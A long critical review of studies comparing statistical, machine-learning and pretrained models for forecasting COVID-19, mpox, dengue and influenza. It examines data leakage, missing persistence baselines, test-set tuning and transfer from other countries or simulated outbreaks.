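In Kenya, a random forest forecast COVID-19 counts most accurately and ARIMA least accurately. In *Statistical, machine learning, and deep learning models for COVID-19 forecasting in Kenya*, Kiarie, Mwalili and colleagues (2025) compared six models on daily data from 15 April 2020 to 26 August 2021. They trained the models on the first 80% of the series and tested one-day-ahead forecasts on the rest, roughly the last hundred days. For total cases, the random forest had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 0.27%. Three recurrent neural networks, including an LSTM, had errors between 1.5% and 2.5%. Support vector regression, an older machine-learning method, had an error of 26%, and ARIMA had an error of 82%.

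In Malaysia a hybrid did best. Mahmud (2025), in *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, used daily counts from 4 January to 18 September 2021 and kept the last 39 days for testing. New cases were high but falling by the final week, from 19,550 on 12 September to about 17,600 on the 18th. The hybrid first fits an ARIMA model, then trains an LSTM on ARIMA's errors and adds the two forecasts together. The percentage errors were:

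| Target | ARIMA | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 6.55% | 8.09% | 6.43% |
| Recoveries | 8.07% | 11.35% | 8.06% |
| Deaths | 14.39% | 42.06% | 15.28% |

ARIMA beat the LSTM on all three targets, although Mahmud claims the opposite in the discussion. The hybrid was only slightly more accurate than ARIMA. For new cases, it cut the average error from 1,326 a day to 1,298. The difference between the two was significant only for deaths under a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the gap between two models' errors is larger than chance would explain. Even for deaths, the hybrid had the lower squared error but the higher absolute and percentage errors.

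Persistence beat four other models in every country tested by Satwani and Mishra (2026) in *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches*. They used daily cases in India, the United States, Italy and Japan from 22 January 2020 to 9 March 2023 and held out the last 223 days. The other models were a mechanistic model with an exposed group (SEIR), a random forest, and two hybrids that used machine learning to predict either the SEIR model's transmission rate or its errors. None of these four predicted a new wave in advance.

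The 2020 comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies copied their design. Barman (2020), in *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting of COVID-19 Cases*, forecast cumulative cases in the United States, Italy, Spain and Germany from data up to 25 May 2020. For forecasts one day ahead, ARIMA's errors ranged from 0.07% to 0.22% and the simplest LSTM's from 0.08% to 0.23%. Neither model was clearly better, and some more elaborate LSTMs did worse.

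### Errors on daily and cumulative counts

Errors of a tenth of a percent look astonishing next to the 6% to 8% in Malaysia, but the targets are different. A cumulative total contains every case since the start of the outbreak, and the forecaster already knows nearly all of them. Write $C_t$ for the total on day $t$ and $y_t$ for that day's new cases. For a forecast one day ahead,

$$\frac{|\hat{C}_t - C_t|}{C_t} = \frac{|\hat{y}_t - y_t|}{y_t} \times \frac{y_t}{C_t}$$

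The percentage error on the total equals the percentage error on the new cases, multiplied by the share of the total that is new. Suppose a country has recorded 200,000 cases by yesterday and records 1,000 more today:

| Forecast of today's new cases | Error on new cases | Error on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.25% |
| 1,500 | 50% | 0.25% |

On cumulative counts, a model that predicts the sudden end of the epidemic can be "99.5% accurate". A late test period makes any model look better on this measure, because the percentage error shrinks as the total grows. If yesterday's total had been 4,000, the forecast of 500 new cases would have missed the new total by 10%.

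*A novel ensemble ARIMA-LSTM approach for evaluating COVID-19 cases*, by Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, mainly uses total confirmed cases in India, Brazil, Russia and the United States. The hybrid model had an error of 2.4%, against 3.6% for an LSTM. With the numbers in the example, 2.4% of the total equals nearly five days of new cases. Without the daily counts, a reader can't tell whether the hybrid's forecast was good.

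### Models that receive different information

ARIMA's error in Kenya is suspiciously large. It missed by 10,917 cases on average in a series that never exceeded 21,393, while the best neural network missed by 177. A one-day ARIMA forecast starts from the latest count, so it should rarely miss by much more than the count changes in a day. The most likely explanation is that ARIMA forecast the whole test period at once, while the other models received the true counts for the previous 30 days before each forecast. If so, the difference in error reflects the other models' access to recent counts more than their quality.

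A random forest can't forecast counts above its training range, so the error of 0.27% in Kenya means that the test counts stayed almost entirely within that range, unless test days leaked into the training data. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model would forecast a bigger wave.

Kiarie and colleagues also report that the same model performed best for severe cases, critical cases and deaths, but these results add little to the one for total cases because the four series rise and fall together. In their summary statistics, severe cases are 47.6% of total cases at the minimum, mean and maximum, and deaths are 40% of critical cases at all three.

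The study by Satwani and Mishra may have the opposite imbalance. Their SEIR model had to run for up to 223 days after its last fit, so its larger error than persistence is weak evidence about forecasts one week ahead. The size of the gap would be even less informative if persistence could use each new day's count while the SEIR model could not.

Information can also leak from the test period into the training data. Satwani and Mishra smoothed their data with a seven-day average centred on each day, so the last training value includes three days from the test period. Three days out of 223 can't explain their main result, but the same smoothing would matter a great deal in a test of three-day forecasts. They also used the full series, including the test period, to decide which extreme values to cap.

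Cross-validation causes a worse leak if researchers ignore the order of the days. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation splits the data into ten random groups and tests the model on each group after training it on the other nine. A model forecasting 15 March may then have been trained on data from both 14 and 16 March. In PeerJ's *Review History*, a peer reviewer of a COVID-19 model comparison raises this problem and asks how the ten folds reflect the timeline.

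Almost all retrospective studies also give their models corrected counts that forecasters did not have at the time.

### Missing baselines and tuned settings

Kiarie and colleagues, Mahmud, and Barman all omitted a persistence forecast, which repeats the last count, so their percentage errors can't show whether their models improved on it.

Kolozsvári, Bérczes and colleagues (2020) tested recurrent networks without a rival model for comparison in an early study, *Predicting the Epidemic Curve of the Coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2) Disease (COVID-19)*. They aligned 17 countries by the date of their first case and averaged their daily new cases per 100,000 people up to 10 April 2020, using only Hubei province for China. They trained an LSTM on the average curve and forecast the rest of the first wave, up to about day 90, in seven countries, including Hungary, Italy and the United States. They retrained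 one version of the model after every step and kept the other fixed.

The average included nearly all the countries for the first 30 days, but its last part came from Hubei alone. Forecasts for later days therefore assumed, in effect, that Italy or the United States would follow Hubei's decline. Kolozsvári and colleagues judged the errors low, but compared the two versions only with each other and with the observed counts. They correctly warned that further peaks were possible, but they tested the network only on the first wave, so the test gives no evidence that it could predict a second.

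Another common flaw is to choose a model's settings using the test period. An ARIMA model has three settings: how many past values it uses, how many times it differences the series, and how many past errors it uses. Mahmud let each range from 0 to 9 and picked the combinations with the lowest errors out of 1,000. Those errors are identical to the ones in the final results, so Mahmud chose the models using the test data. For new cases, the chosen model differenced the series four times, which lets its forecasts follow a cubic curve. A forecaster would have had little reason to choose that setting without knowing the outcome.

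With so many candidates and only 39 test days, some will fit well by luck. The usual remedy is to choose the settings on a separate validation period and use the test period only once. Mahmud set aside a validation period, from 3 July to 10 August 2021, but then used it as extra training data for the final ARIMA models. Barman was stricter with the LSTMs, training each from 100 random starting points and keeping the one with the lowest validation error. The ARIMA settings, by contrast, were just the ones that performed best.

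### One split tests one phase

Even a clean comparison with a good baseline is limited if it uses only one train-test split, because the models may rank differently in the next phase of the epidemic.

Mpox gives the clearest evidence that the best model varies between countries. *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* compared models on the 2022–23 mpox epidemic in several countries. The models included ARIMA, other statistical methods such as generalised additive models (GAMs, which fit a smooth curve to the data), and two "sub-epidemic" frameworks, which build an epidemic curve from several smaller overlapping ones. An average of sub-epidemic models did best in Brazil and the United Kingdom, and ARIMA did best in France. In the United States, the sub-epidemic average did best on counts from Our World in Data, a research website, but a GAM did best on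 counts from the CDC.

The results show more of a pattern when split by phase. The statistical models performed best most often while cases were rising, and the sub-epidemic frameworks did so afterwards. In an earlier version of the study, *Retrospective evaluation of short-term forecast performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, the GAM had the lowest average errors and weighted interval score (WIS) during the rise. One sub-epidemic framework did best on most measures at the peak and during the decline, and the other did best once cases had settled at a low level. A study with a single split between training and test data would have identified only one of these models as the best. Errors also shrank for all the models as cases fell, so every method looks accurate when tested on the tail of an epidemic.

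Studies of COVID-19 show similar reversals. *Comparison of ARIMA, ES, GRNN and ARIMA–GRNN hybrid models*, a study of the second wave, found ARIMA best for new cases in India and a hybrid of ARIMA and a neural network best in the United States. A model that fits past counts well may also still forecast poorly. In *Analysis of Reproduction Number R0 of COVID-19 Using Current Health Expenditure*, ARIMA closely matched counts from the first and second waves but was poor at predicting new cases, particularly how they would level off after a wave.

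One remedy is to forecast from many dates. *Forecasting COVID-19 Confirmed Cases Using Empirical Data Analysis in Korea* divided the period from 20 January to 26 October 2020 into 19 cases, fitted ARIMA to each, and stressed that a forecast's usefulness depends heavily on when it is made. But it covered only one country and used cumulative counts.

### Ten countries and many forecast dates

*Model-based ensembles* (Drews, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea to ten countries: the United States, India, Brazil, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Argentina and Colombia. COVID-19 had reached them at different times, so they were in somewhat different phases on any given date. The researchers made "re-forecasts", meaning forecasts calculated afterwards as if from an earlier date, and compared them with the numbers of active infections up to 28 November 2020.

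They deliberately used two very simple models, the basic susceptible–infectious–recovered (SIR) model and Holt-Winters smoothing, a classical method that extends a series' level, trend and repeating seasonal pattern. They fitted the SIR model 25 times for each country, each time to about one month of data, starting with May 2020 and moving forward a week at a time. Each week they also averaged the five most recent SIR models and scored that average up to 35 days ahead. They trained Holt-Winters on 120 days and forecast the next 60, in each of five overlapping windows.

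The averaged forecasts typically missed by about 20% at horizons of up to roughly 20 days. In some cases they stayed that accurate for 30 to 35 days, and in others for less than two weeks. The largest errors came when the epidemic changed abruptly, as in Europe in autumn 2020. Forecasts were worst for Italy and Argentina, with errors approaching 40% to 50%. No model predicted anything close to Italy's steep autumn rise, and Argentina's records were inconsistent.

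The models matched Russia's epidemic fairly well in the first two windows but very badly in the third. A single split would have hidden this change, and a study that stopped after the second window would have judged the models successful in Russia.

In nearly every country and window, a few forecasts stayed useful for the full 60 days while others missed the trend completely. A forecaster has no way of knowing in advance which ones to trust. This variation also explains how a paper that reports one forecast from one date can show an impressive result.

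The simple models also did better in India and the three South American countries than in the United Kingdom and the United States. Drews and colleagues wonder whether economic development or culture might partly explain the difference, but they call this speculation, and ten countries are too few to test it.

This design is much better than a single split for judging whether accuracy lasts, but it can't show which kind of model is best because it includes no neural network, tree-based model or persistence baseline. Active infections are also easier to forecast than daily new cases. Each infected person stays in the count until recovery or death, so the number changes slowly. The count also depends on how well a country records recoveries.

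### A benchmark of 40 epidemic datasets

The widest retrospective comparison is *EpiCastBench*, which Panja and colleagues published in May 2026. Of its 40 datasets, 21 cover COVID-19 and nine cover dengue. Influenza, Zika, chikungunya and tuberculosis have two each, and measles and chickenpox have one each. Every dataset contains between 4 and 107 parallel series, from regions of one country or from several countries. The shortest dataset has 60 time points and the longest has 2,088.

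The benchmark compares 15 models under the same conditions, with persistence as the baseline. Panja and colleagues class four of them as classical machine learning: random forest, XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting), DLinear (a simple linear model) and KAN, although KAN is a recent type of neural network. Eight more are other neural networks, including LSTM and transformer models. The last two, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2, are pretrained time-series models, which the researchers used without further training. The benchmark doesn't include ARIMA. The researchers also left out vector autoregression, a related model for multiple series, because long runs of zeros make its estimates unstable.

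There are three horizons. For daily data they are 7, 14 and 30 days, for weekly data 4, 8 and 12 weeks, and for monthly data 6, 12 and 24 months. The main score is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). In its standard form, for $h$ forecasts and $n$ training observations, it is

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

The numerator is the average forecast error. The denominator is the average change from one observation to the next in the training data, which is also the average error of a one-step persistence forecast on those data. Dividing by it puts errors from large and small epidemics on the same scale.

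The two pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, performed best. TimesFM ranked first at the longest horizon, with an average rank of 2.21 out of 15, and Chronos-2 ranked first at the other two. The difference between them was not statistically significant, but their lead over most of the other models was. Random forest, XGBoost, DLinear and KAN came close at short horizons but fell behind at longer ones. These four often beat LSTM and transformer models, whose results varied much more across datasets. Persistence had the highest median error at every horizon.

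The ranking changed with the disease. The pretrained models did best on airborne diseases and influenza, while the classical group did better on the spikier mosquito-borne diseases and on chickenpox. The classical group also sometimes did best on short series with many zeros, especially at short horizons. A health authority with five years of monthly dengue counts therefore can't assume that the model with the best overall results is the right choice.

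Persistence came last here but first in the study by Satwani and Mishra. Smoothing could explain part of the difference. Satwani and Mishra used a seven-day average, which removes the weekday pattern. Consecutive averages also share six of their seven days, so the latest value is a good guide to the next. In unsmoothed daily data, persistence may repeat a low Sunday count for the whole week ahead.

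### Limits of the benchmark

All the forecasts are single numbers, so the benchmark can't show how well any model estimates its uncertainty. Panja and colleagues also kept nearly all settings at their defaults and trained every network for 50 passes through the data. They point out that tuning could improve the results, and networks such as LSTM would probably benefit most. The standard input to a network is 24 observations, which covers two years of monthly data but less than half a year of weekly data.

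The significance tests treat the 40 datasets as independent, but many overlap. The 21 COVID-19 datasets follow the same pandemic, and the two influenza datasets both cover the United States and end on the same day. The evidence that the pretrained models lead is therefore weaker than it would be with 40 independent datasets.

Panja and colleagues don't score epidemic phases separately, and the number of forecast dates they used is unclear. They call their test "fixed-origin", which means one forecast date per series, but also "rolling-window", which normally means many. The lengths of the series suggest a single date, at least for the longest horizon. A model that learns to predict 12 observations from the previous 24 needs at least 36 for training. China's tuberculosis dataset has 60 months, so holding out the last 24 leaves 36 and no room for a second forecast date. Spain's COVID-19 dataset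 has 65 days. Holding out 30 would leave 35, one too few, and Spain's is the only dataset missing from the longest test.

If the other tests also used only the end of each series, they provide little evidence of how well the models forecast turning points. Twelve of the 21 COVID-19 datasets end in 2023 or 2024, after the pandemic's largest waves. Both influenza datasets end on 20 September 2020, so even the 12-week test would fall in summer, when there is little influenza. The pretrained models' good results on influenza would then show that they can forecast a quiet season, which is much easier than forecasting a winter peak.

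The pretrained models' results are also in doubt because the models may have been trained on some of the test data. All 40 datasets are public, and the latest ends in May 2024, more than a year before the publication of Chronos-2. If a model's training data included one of these series, its forecast could partly reproduce what it was trained on. The main text of *EpiCastBench* reports no check for this. Prior exposure could also explain the models' success on airborne diseases, which Panja and colleagues attribute to the more regular patterns of those diseases. Most of the airborne-disease datasets are about COVID-19, whose counts are among the most widely copied epidemic data in the world.

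Removing exact copies from the training data would not fully solve the problem, because a neighbouring country's series can show the same wave. The safest test uses outbreaks that began after the model's training data ended, or forecasts saved before the counts were reported.

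## Training on other countries, other diseases and simulated epidemics

Three years of daily counts from one country contain only a few waves. To give a model more examples, researchers add data from other countries, other diseases or simulated epidemics. These contain many more rises and peaks, but they also reflect other reporting systems, other policies and sometimes another virus, so they can make a forecast worse.

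### Adding European data to forecasts for Cyprus

In *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026) forecast daily COVID-19 cases in Cyprus for the next seven days. They trained XGBoost and a transformer on Cypriot data alone, then on data from Cyprus and other European countries together. The data cover 46 countries from January 2020 to December 2022.

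Each training example pairs a short run of counts, usually 14 days, with the seven days that followed. The pooled model gets examples from Germany and Malta side by side, with no label for the country, so the counts need a common scale. The researchers took logarithms and then standardised each country separately:

$$z = \frac{\log(1 + x) - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $x$ is the daily count, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logged counts in country $c$. A $z$ of 0 is an average day for that country and a $z$ of 2 is a very high one, whatever its population. If a country reports a constant share of its cases, that share nearly cancels out too, as it does with growth rates. But the same growth changes $z$ by different amounts in different countries. A doubling of cases raises $z$ by 0.69 where $\sigma_c$ is 1, but by only 0.35 where it is 2.

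Some countries reported only once a week, so the researchers spread each weekly total evenly over the seven days. This fills the gaps, but a forecaster working on a Wednesday wouldn't yet know a total published on Sunday.

The researchers also grouped the countries by how closely their counts followed those of Cyprus. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of the days instead of the counts. Greece had the highest correlation, at 0.68. Twenty-six countries reached the threshold of 0.3 and 19 fell below it.

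Three train-test splits covered different phases. In the first, training stopped halfway through Cyprus's largest wave, in the winter of 2021–22, and the test covered the rest of that wave and a smaller one the next summer. In the second, the training data included three smaller waves and the test period had none. The third tested the models on the last part of the series. These are the mean absolute percentage errors (MAPE) on the first split, with a 14-day input:

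| Forecast | Whole test period | Inside waves | Between waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 32.0% | 30.2% | 34.6% |
| ARIMA | 31.2% | 28.8% | 34.6% |
| XGBoost, Cyprus only | 27.4% | 29.1% | 25.0% |
| XGBoost, all countries | 24.5% | 23.5% | 25.9% |
| Transformer, Cyprus only | 32.4% | 34.8% | 28.8% |
| Transformer, all countries | 24.1% | 24.3% | 23.8% |

XGBoost improved only during the waves, and its error rose slightly between them. The transformer improved in both periods. The absolute errors are stronger evidence for pooling. When trained on Cypriot data alone, XGBoost was off by an average of 461 cases a day, worse than persistence at 445. When trained on all the countries, it was off by 361.

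On the other two splits, the average of the last seven days had percentage errors of 22.1% and 24.5%, lower than those of any model fitted only to Cyprus. XGBoost's errors were 25.3% and 25.1% when fitted only to Cyprus, and pooling cut them to 19.2% and 20.3%. Pooling made forecasts slightly worse between waves on the first split, but that isn't a general rule, because it helped in the second test period, which contains no waves.

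Input length also matters. With seven days of input instead of 14, pooling raised XGBoost's percentage error on the first split from 27.5% to 28.3%. Komodromos and colleagues chose 14 days because it gave the best pooled results on that split, so the first table somewhat favors pooling. The other two splits are better evidence because the choice didn't depend on them.

Countries that correlated weakly with Cyprus helped almost as much as strongly correlated ones. XGBoost's error was 25.1% when only the weakly correlated countries were added and 24.4% when only the strongly correlated ones were. This is probably because the correlation compares the same calendar days, while the model uses 14-day windows without dates. A country whose wave came six weeks earlier can correlate weakly with Cyprus and still provide useful examples of how cases rise and peak.

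The training set always included Cypriot data. The study therefore shows, for one country, that adding foreign data can improve a model that already has local data. It doesn't test whether a model trained only on data from other countries would work in Cyprus.

### Tests that leave a whole country out

Few studies withhold all of a country's data from training, and some of those that do aren't forecasting future counts. *Impacts of worldwide individual non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission across waves* estimated the effects of government measures in 93 randomly chosen countries, then used those estimates to predict growth rates in 40 others. Across 50 repetitions, the median squared error was 1.4. That figure doesn't show whether the model beat a simple rule, such as assuming the average growth rate everywhere. The model also used the measures actually in force, which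 a forecaster would have had to guess.

*Tracking COVID-19 using online search* transferred models from Italy to other countries in spring 2020. The models estimated current confirmed cases from the frequency of searches about symptoms. To use them elsewhere, the researchers matched each Italian query to queries in the other country's language whose frequency changed similarly over time. They point out that the resulting estimates reflect Italy's clinical reporting system. The transferred model therefore roughly estimates how many cases a country would report if it tested as Italy did, which can differ a lot from the number it actually reports.

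Other studies use the word "transfer" more loosely. *Transfer-recursive-ensemble learning for multi-day COVID-19 prediction in India using recurrent neural networks* trained its networks first on four other countries and then on Indian data from February 2020 to December 2021, so they had nearly two years of local data before making a forecast. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Forecasting the Prevalence of COVID-19 Pandemic* describes an LSTM that comes closer to a real transfer. Its developers trained it on the United States and Italy and applied it to France, Germany, India, Brazil and Nepal. The review calls the approach successful but warns that preventive measures could affect its accuracy.

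Dengue provides a more demanding test. Shukla, Panja and colleagues (2026), in *TREA-Net*, used long records from Colombia and Nicaragua to improve eight-week forecasts in Mexico and Malaysia. They began with two forecasts for each region, one from an ordinary forecasting model and one from a mechanistic model driven by recent dengue cases, temperature and rainfall. A small network, trained only on Colombia and Nicaragua, took both forecasts and the gap between them and produced a correction $c$. In the new country, the researchers kept that network fixed and estimated just two numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

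$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = \hat{y}_{\text{old}} + \gamma\, c + \beta$$

They estimated these from the first 78 or 104 weeks of local data and tested on the following weeks. The correction lowered the error in nine of ten settings. Combining it with TiRex, a pretrained time-series model, gave the lowest errors.

This is good evidence that something learned in two countries can help in two others with little local data. It is harder to say what was learned, because the corrected forecasts also include the weather-driven model, which could have helped even without the Colombian and Nicaraguan records.

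### Meta-learning across countries and regions

Pooled training looks for a single set of parameter values that works well on average. Meta-learning instead looks for a good starting point, from which a little training on a new place produces a good model. The usual method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), divides each country's data into a part for fitting and a part for checking. From the current starting values $\theta$, it takes a small training step for each country $i$, then changes $\theta$ according to how well the adjusted models do on the second part:

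$$\theta_i' = \theta - a\,\nabla L_i^{\text{fit}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - b \sum_i \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{check}}(\theta_i')$$

$L$ is the forecast error, $\nabla$ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and $a$ and $b$ set the size of the steps. Suppose the right coefficient on last week's trend is 0.2 in one country and 0.8 in another. A pooled model that doesn't distinguish the two countries will learn a coefficient of about 0.5, which is wrong for both. A meta-learned model may also start near 0.5, but a few steps on local data should move the coefficient most of the way to the right value.

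Panagopoulos, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis (2020), in *Transfer Graph Neural Networks for Pandemic Forecasting*, used this method for the first COVID-19 wave in Italy, Spain, France and England. Their network forecasts each region's cases from its own recent cases and those of other regions, weighted by how many people travelled between them according to Facebook phone data. They began forecasting on the 15th day of each country's data, for up to 14 days ahead. Two weeks of data are very little for a neural network, and the version that started from other countries' models performed best.

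The test may have been easier than forecasting in real time. If the training data included the other countries' full series, they contained weeks that were still in the future on the forecast date. The Italian data begin on 24 February 2020, the other three series begin between 10 and 13 March, and all four end on 12 May. Panagopoulos and colleagues argue that a model trained on a country further into its epidemic can learn the later phases, but in late March a French forecaster had no complete European wave to learn from.

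In a 2023 study cited by Komodromos and colleagues, Moon and colleagues applied meta-learning to seasonal influenza. They used data from several regions to find shared starting values, then adjusted these values to a target region with limited data. Influenza suits this approach because it returns most winters, so each region has several seasons of data.

### Steering an influenza model into the COVID-19 period

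In the United States, doctors report the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness. COVID-19 pushed this share up in March 2020, at a time of year when it normally falls. Models trained on past influenza seasons missed the rise. *Steering a Historical Disease Forecasting Model Under a Pandemic* (Rodríguez, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2020) introduces CALI-Net, which adapts one of these models, EpiDeep, to the pandemic.

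EpiDeep forecasts by comparing the current season with earlier ones, here using data going back to 2004. CALI-Net adds a second network that uses COVID-related data, including confirmed cases, hospital admissions, tests, home thermometer readings and health-related tweets. It covers ten US regions and the nation in a single model because only a few weeks of such data existed.

The main risk is negative transfer, in which the old model's knowledge makes the new forecasts worse. To limit it, the researchers trained the second network to imitate EpiDeep only where EpiDeep had been accurate. Each training example $i$ gets a weight:

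$$\Phi_i = 1 - \frac{(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\eta}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is EpiDeep's forecast, $y_i$ is the observed value and $\eta$ is the range of EpiDeep's squared errors. If the squared errors run from 0 to 4, an example with a squared error of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.9, and the example with the largest error gets 0.

Between late February and mid-March 2020, when the share was rising, CALI-Net's one-week forecasts beat EpiDeep's in all ten regions and nationally. During the decline over the next four weeks, they beat EpiDeep's in six of the 11 series. Over the whole seven weeks, CALI-Net and Delta Density, a leading statistical model for influenza, were each the best model in five series.

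The result for the rise mostly shows the value of the new data, since EpiDeep had no information about COVID-19. The decline is a better test of transfer. Two networks with the same COVID-related data but no influenza history kept predicting a flat or rising national curve, while CALI-Net followed the fall. Data from past influenza seasons therefore helped even in a very unusual year. However, the evidence comes from one turning point in one country, and the researchers collected their data in May 2020, after that point had passed. Imitating EpiDeep also seemed to make the longer forecasts worse.

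### How pretrained models work without refitting

Developers of pretrained time-series models borrow data much more widely. They train one large network on series from many fields, such as retail, electricity and traffic, to predict how each series continues. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original Chronos rescales each series and rounds the values to a fixed set of levels. A transformer then predicts the next level, much as a language model predicts the next word.

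The user enters an epidemic's recent counts, and the model continues them. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting because the model's weights don't change. All its information about the new epidemic comes from those counts. Rescaling the counts removes differences in size between countries, as using growth rates does. The model extends the rescaled series and converts the result back into cases.

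Some newer models can take several series at once. In a case study of European respiratory infections, *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that forecasting the countries jointly improved the forecasts for the continent. Unlike pooled training, this approach gives the model the other countries' latest counts at the time of the forecast.

Alternatively, researchers can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on local data. Jafari and colleagues studied which kind of pretraining helps most. They forecast influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead in ten US regions, with about twenty years of weekly data. They pretrained two transformers, PatchTST and iTransformer, on different collections and then fine-tuned them. The table gives the average squared error on standardised data:

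| Pretraining data | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.439 | 0.471 |
| Influenza hospital admissions | 0.412 | 0.422 |
| M4, about 100,000 series from many fields | 0.415 | 0.443 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.419 | 0.490 |
| California road traffic | 0.422 | 0.465 |

Training PatchTST on road traffic data improved its forecasts nearly two-thirds as much as training it on hospital admissions did. Much of the benefit must therefore come from general patterns, such as trends and cycles, rather than anything specific to disease. Data from another epidemic isn't always a better source, since training on COVID-19 deaths made iTransformer's forecasts worse.

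The figures for hospital admissions may be too optimistic. Those data cover roughly the last three influenza seasons, and the test period is also at the end of the record. Unless the researchers removed the overlapping weeks, pretraining used data from the same winters the model later had to forecast. The M4 and road traffic data don't have this problem.

Without fine-tuning, the Chronos models had errors between 0.683 and 0.764, which was better than ARIMA (0.962) but much worse than PatchTST with no pretraining. Fine-tuning reduced the one-week error of TimeLLM, which adapts a language model to series of numbers, from 10.4 to 0.34. The team's own combination of several pretrained models had the best result, 0.382.

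This seems to conflict with the benchmark by Panja and colleagues, in which pretrained models generally performed best without any local training. One reason may be that Panja and colleagues tested newer models. Another is that the local networks had much more data to learn from here, about a thousand weeks for each region.

Jafari and colleagues also tested models in US regions absent from the training data. At one week ahead, PatchTST's error was 0.127 on later weeks from its training regions and 0.166 in unseen regions, an increase of 31%. The error of one Chronos model rose by 44%, from 0.151 to 0.218, although it was not trained on influenza-like illness data from any region in either test. The data from the unseen regions must therefore have been harder to forecast. Leaving those regions out of training may have added little or nothing to PatchTST's error, though Jafari and colleagues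 attribute the increase to the difficulty of forecasting for a new region. The LSTM's error rose by 61% and iTransformer's by 94%, both more than the Chronos model's.

This result is encouraging for transfer between places with similar reporting. But the ten regions share one surveillance system and roughly the same influenza season, so the result is weak evidence about transfer from the United States to, say, Kenya.

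### Training on simulated outbreaks

In *Mantis*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model on more than 400 million days of simulated outbreaks and no real data. Their simulator uses mechanistic models of diseases that spread between people, through mosquitoes or through the environment. It randomly sets the features of each outbreak, including how long people stay infectious and how quickly immunity fades. The transmission rate jumps at random dates, which creates several waves. The simulator then turns infections into reported counts by leaving some out, delaying others and adding noise.

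Changes in transmission and changes in reporting are hard to tell apart in real counts, but the simulator can produce both in any combination. The model can then learn from examples that no country has recorded. It takes up to 112 weeks of past data and forecasts up to eight weeks ahead.

The researchers tested Mantis on six diseases without refitting it. For early COVID-19 deaths in US states, its error relative to persistence was 0.65, against 0.66 for the US hub's ensemble. Mantis's relative WIS was 0.63, slightly worse than the ensemble's 0.61. Its relative WIS was between 0.80 and 0.88 on dengue in Brazil, historical smallpox and scarlet fever in the United States, and other series. But the comparison models for these series were weaker, consisting of exponential smoothing, a seasonal ARIMA model and an LSTM whose WIS was worse than persistence's on every disease.

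Matching the ensemble without any COVID-19 data is impressive, but the test was retrospective. The hub teams submitted their forecasts during the pandemic, while Dudley and colleagues designed their simulator years later and made sure it could produce "COVID-like pandemic dynamics". A team in March 2020 wouldn't have known which range of waves and interventions to simulate.

To measure what the simulations contributed, the researchers trained the same large network on real COVID-19 data only, and retrained it as more data arrived. Its error was 262% higher than that of the network trained with simulations. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the comparison with persistence, the error was about 2.35 times that of persistence. The experiment shows that a few months of data can't train such a large network, but not that simulations are better than pooling data from many countries or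 using a smaller model.

Mantis also made large timing errors. In the Brazilian state of Alagoas, it forecast the height of the 2004 dengue surge well but placed the surge 18 weeks too early. Because Mantis was trained on simulated epidemics, any systematic error in the simulator, such as overestimating the effect of interventions, carries over to its forecasts. According to *Reservoir* (2026), which describes the simulated dataset, health agencies in several countries now use the model.

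### Filling in the rest of a season

Influpaint, described in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026), combines simulated and real data. It treats a US influenza season as an image with 52 columns for the weeks and 51 rows for the states and Washington, D.C. The brightness of each pixel represents the number of hospital admissions. The model forecasts by filling in the missing right-hand side of the image.

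They do this with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, they take a complete season $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As the step number $t$ increases, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, until only noise remains. The network learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$. To create a new season, the researchers start with pure noise and remove a little of it at each of 500 steps.

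A forecast must also agree with the weeks already observed. In the first version, the researchers replaced those weeks at every step with the real values, plus noise matched to that step. This often left a visible jump between the last observed week and the first forecast week. A later method, CoPaint, adjusts the observed and missing parts together, which makes the join smoother. The researchers repeat the process 512 times and use the spread of the results to set the prediction intervals. Early in a season, some of the generated curves may keep rising while others have already turned down.

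The training data contained only 20 real seasons, 13 from one surveillance system and seven from another, and 1,240 simulated ones from mechanistic influenza models. Lemaitre and Lessler varied the mix and scored each version on the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons:

| Training data | Total WIS | Compared with the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 30% surveillance, 70% simulated | 647,816 | – |
| 70% surveillance, 30% simulated | 704,939 | 8.8% worse |
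| Surveillance only | 707,704 | 9.2% worse |
| Simulated only | 724,125 | 11.8% worse |

Training on twenty real seasons produced more accurate forecasts than training on 1,240 simulated ones. The two mixed datasets contain the same seasons and differ only in how often the real ones repeat, so the proportions matter as well as the contents. But each row represents a single trained model, and the 70% surveillance mix beat surveillance alone by only 0.4%, which could easily be luck. The best mix has a more convincing advantage, although the researchers identified it using the same two seasons on which they reported its accuracy.

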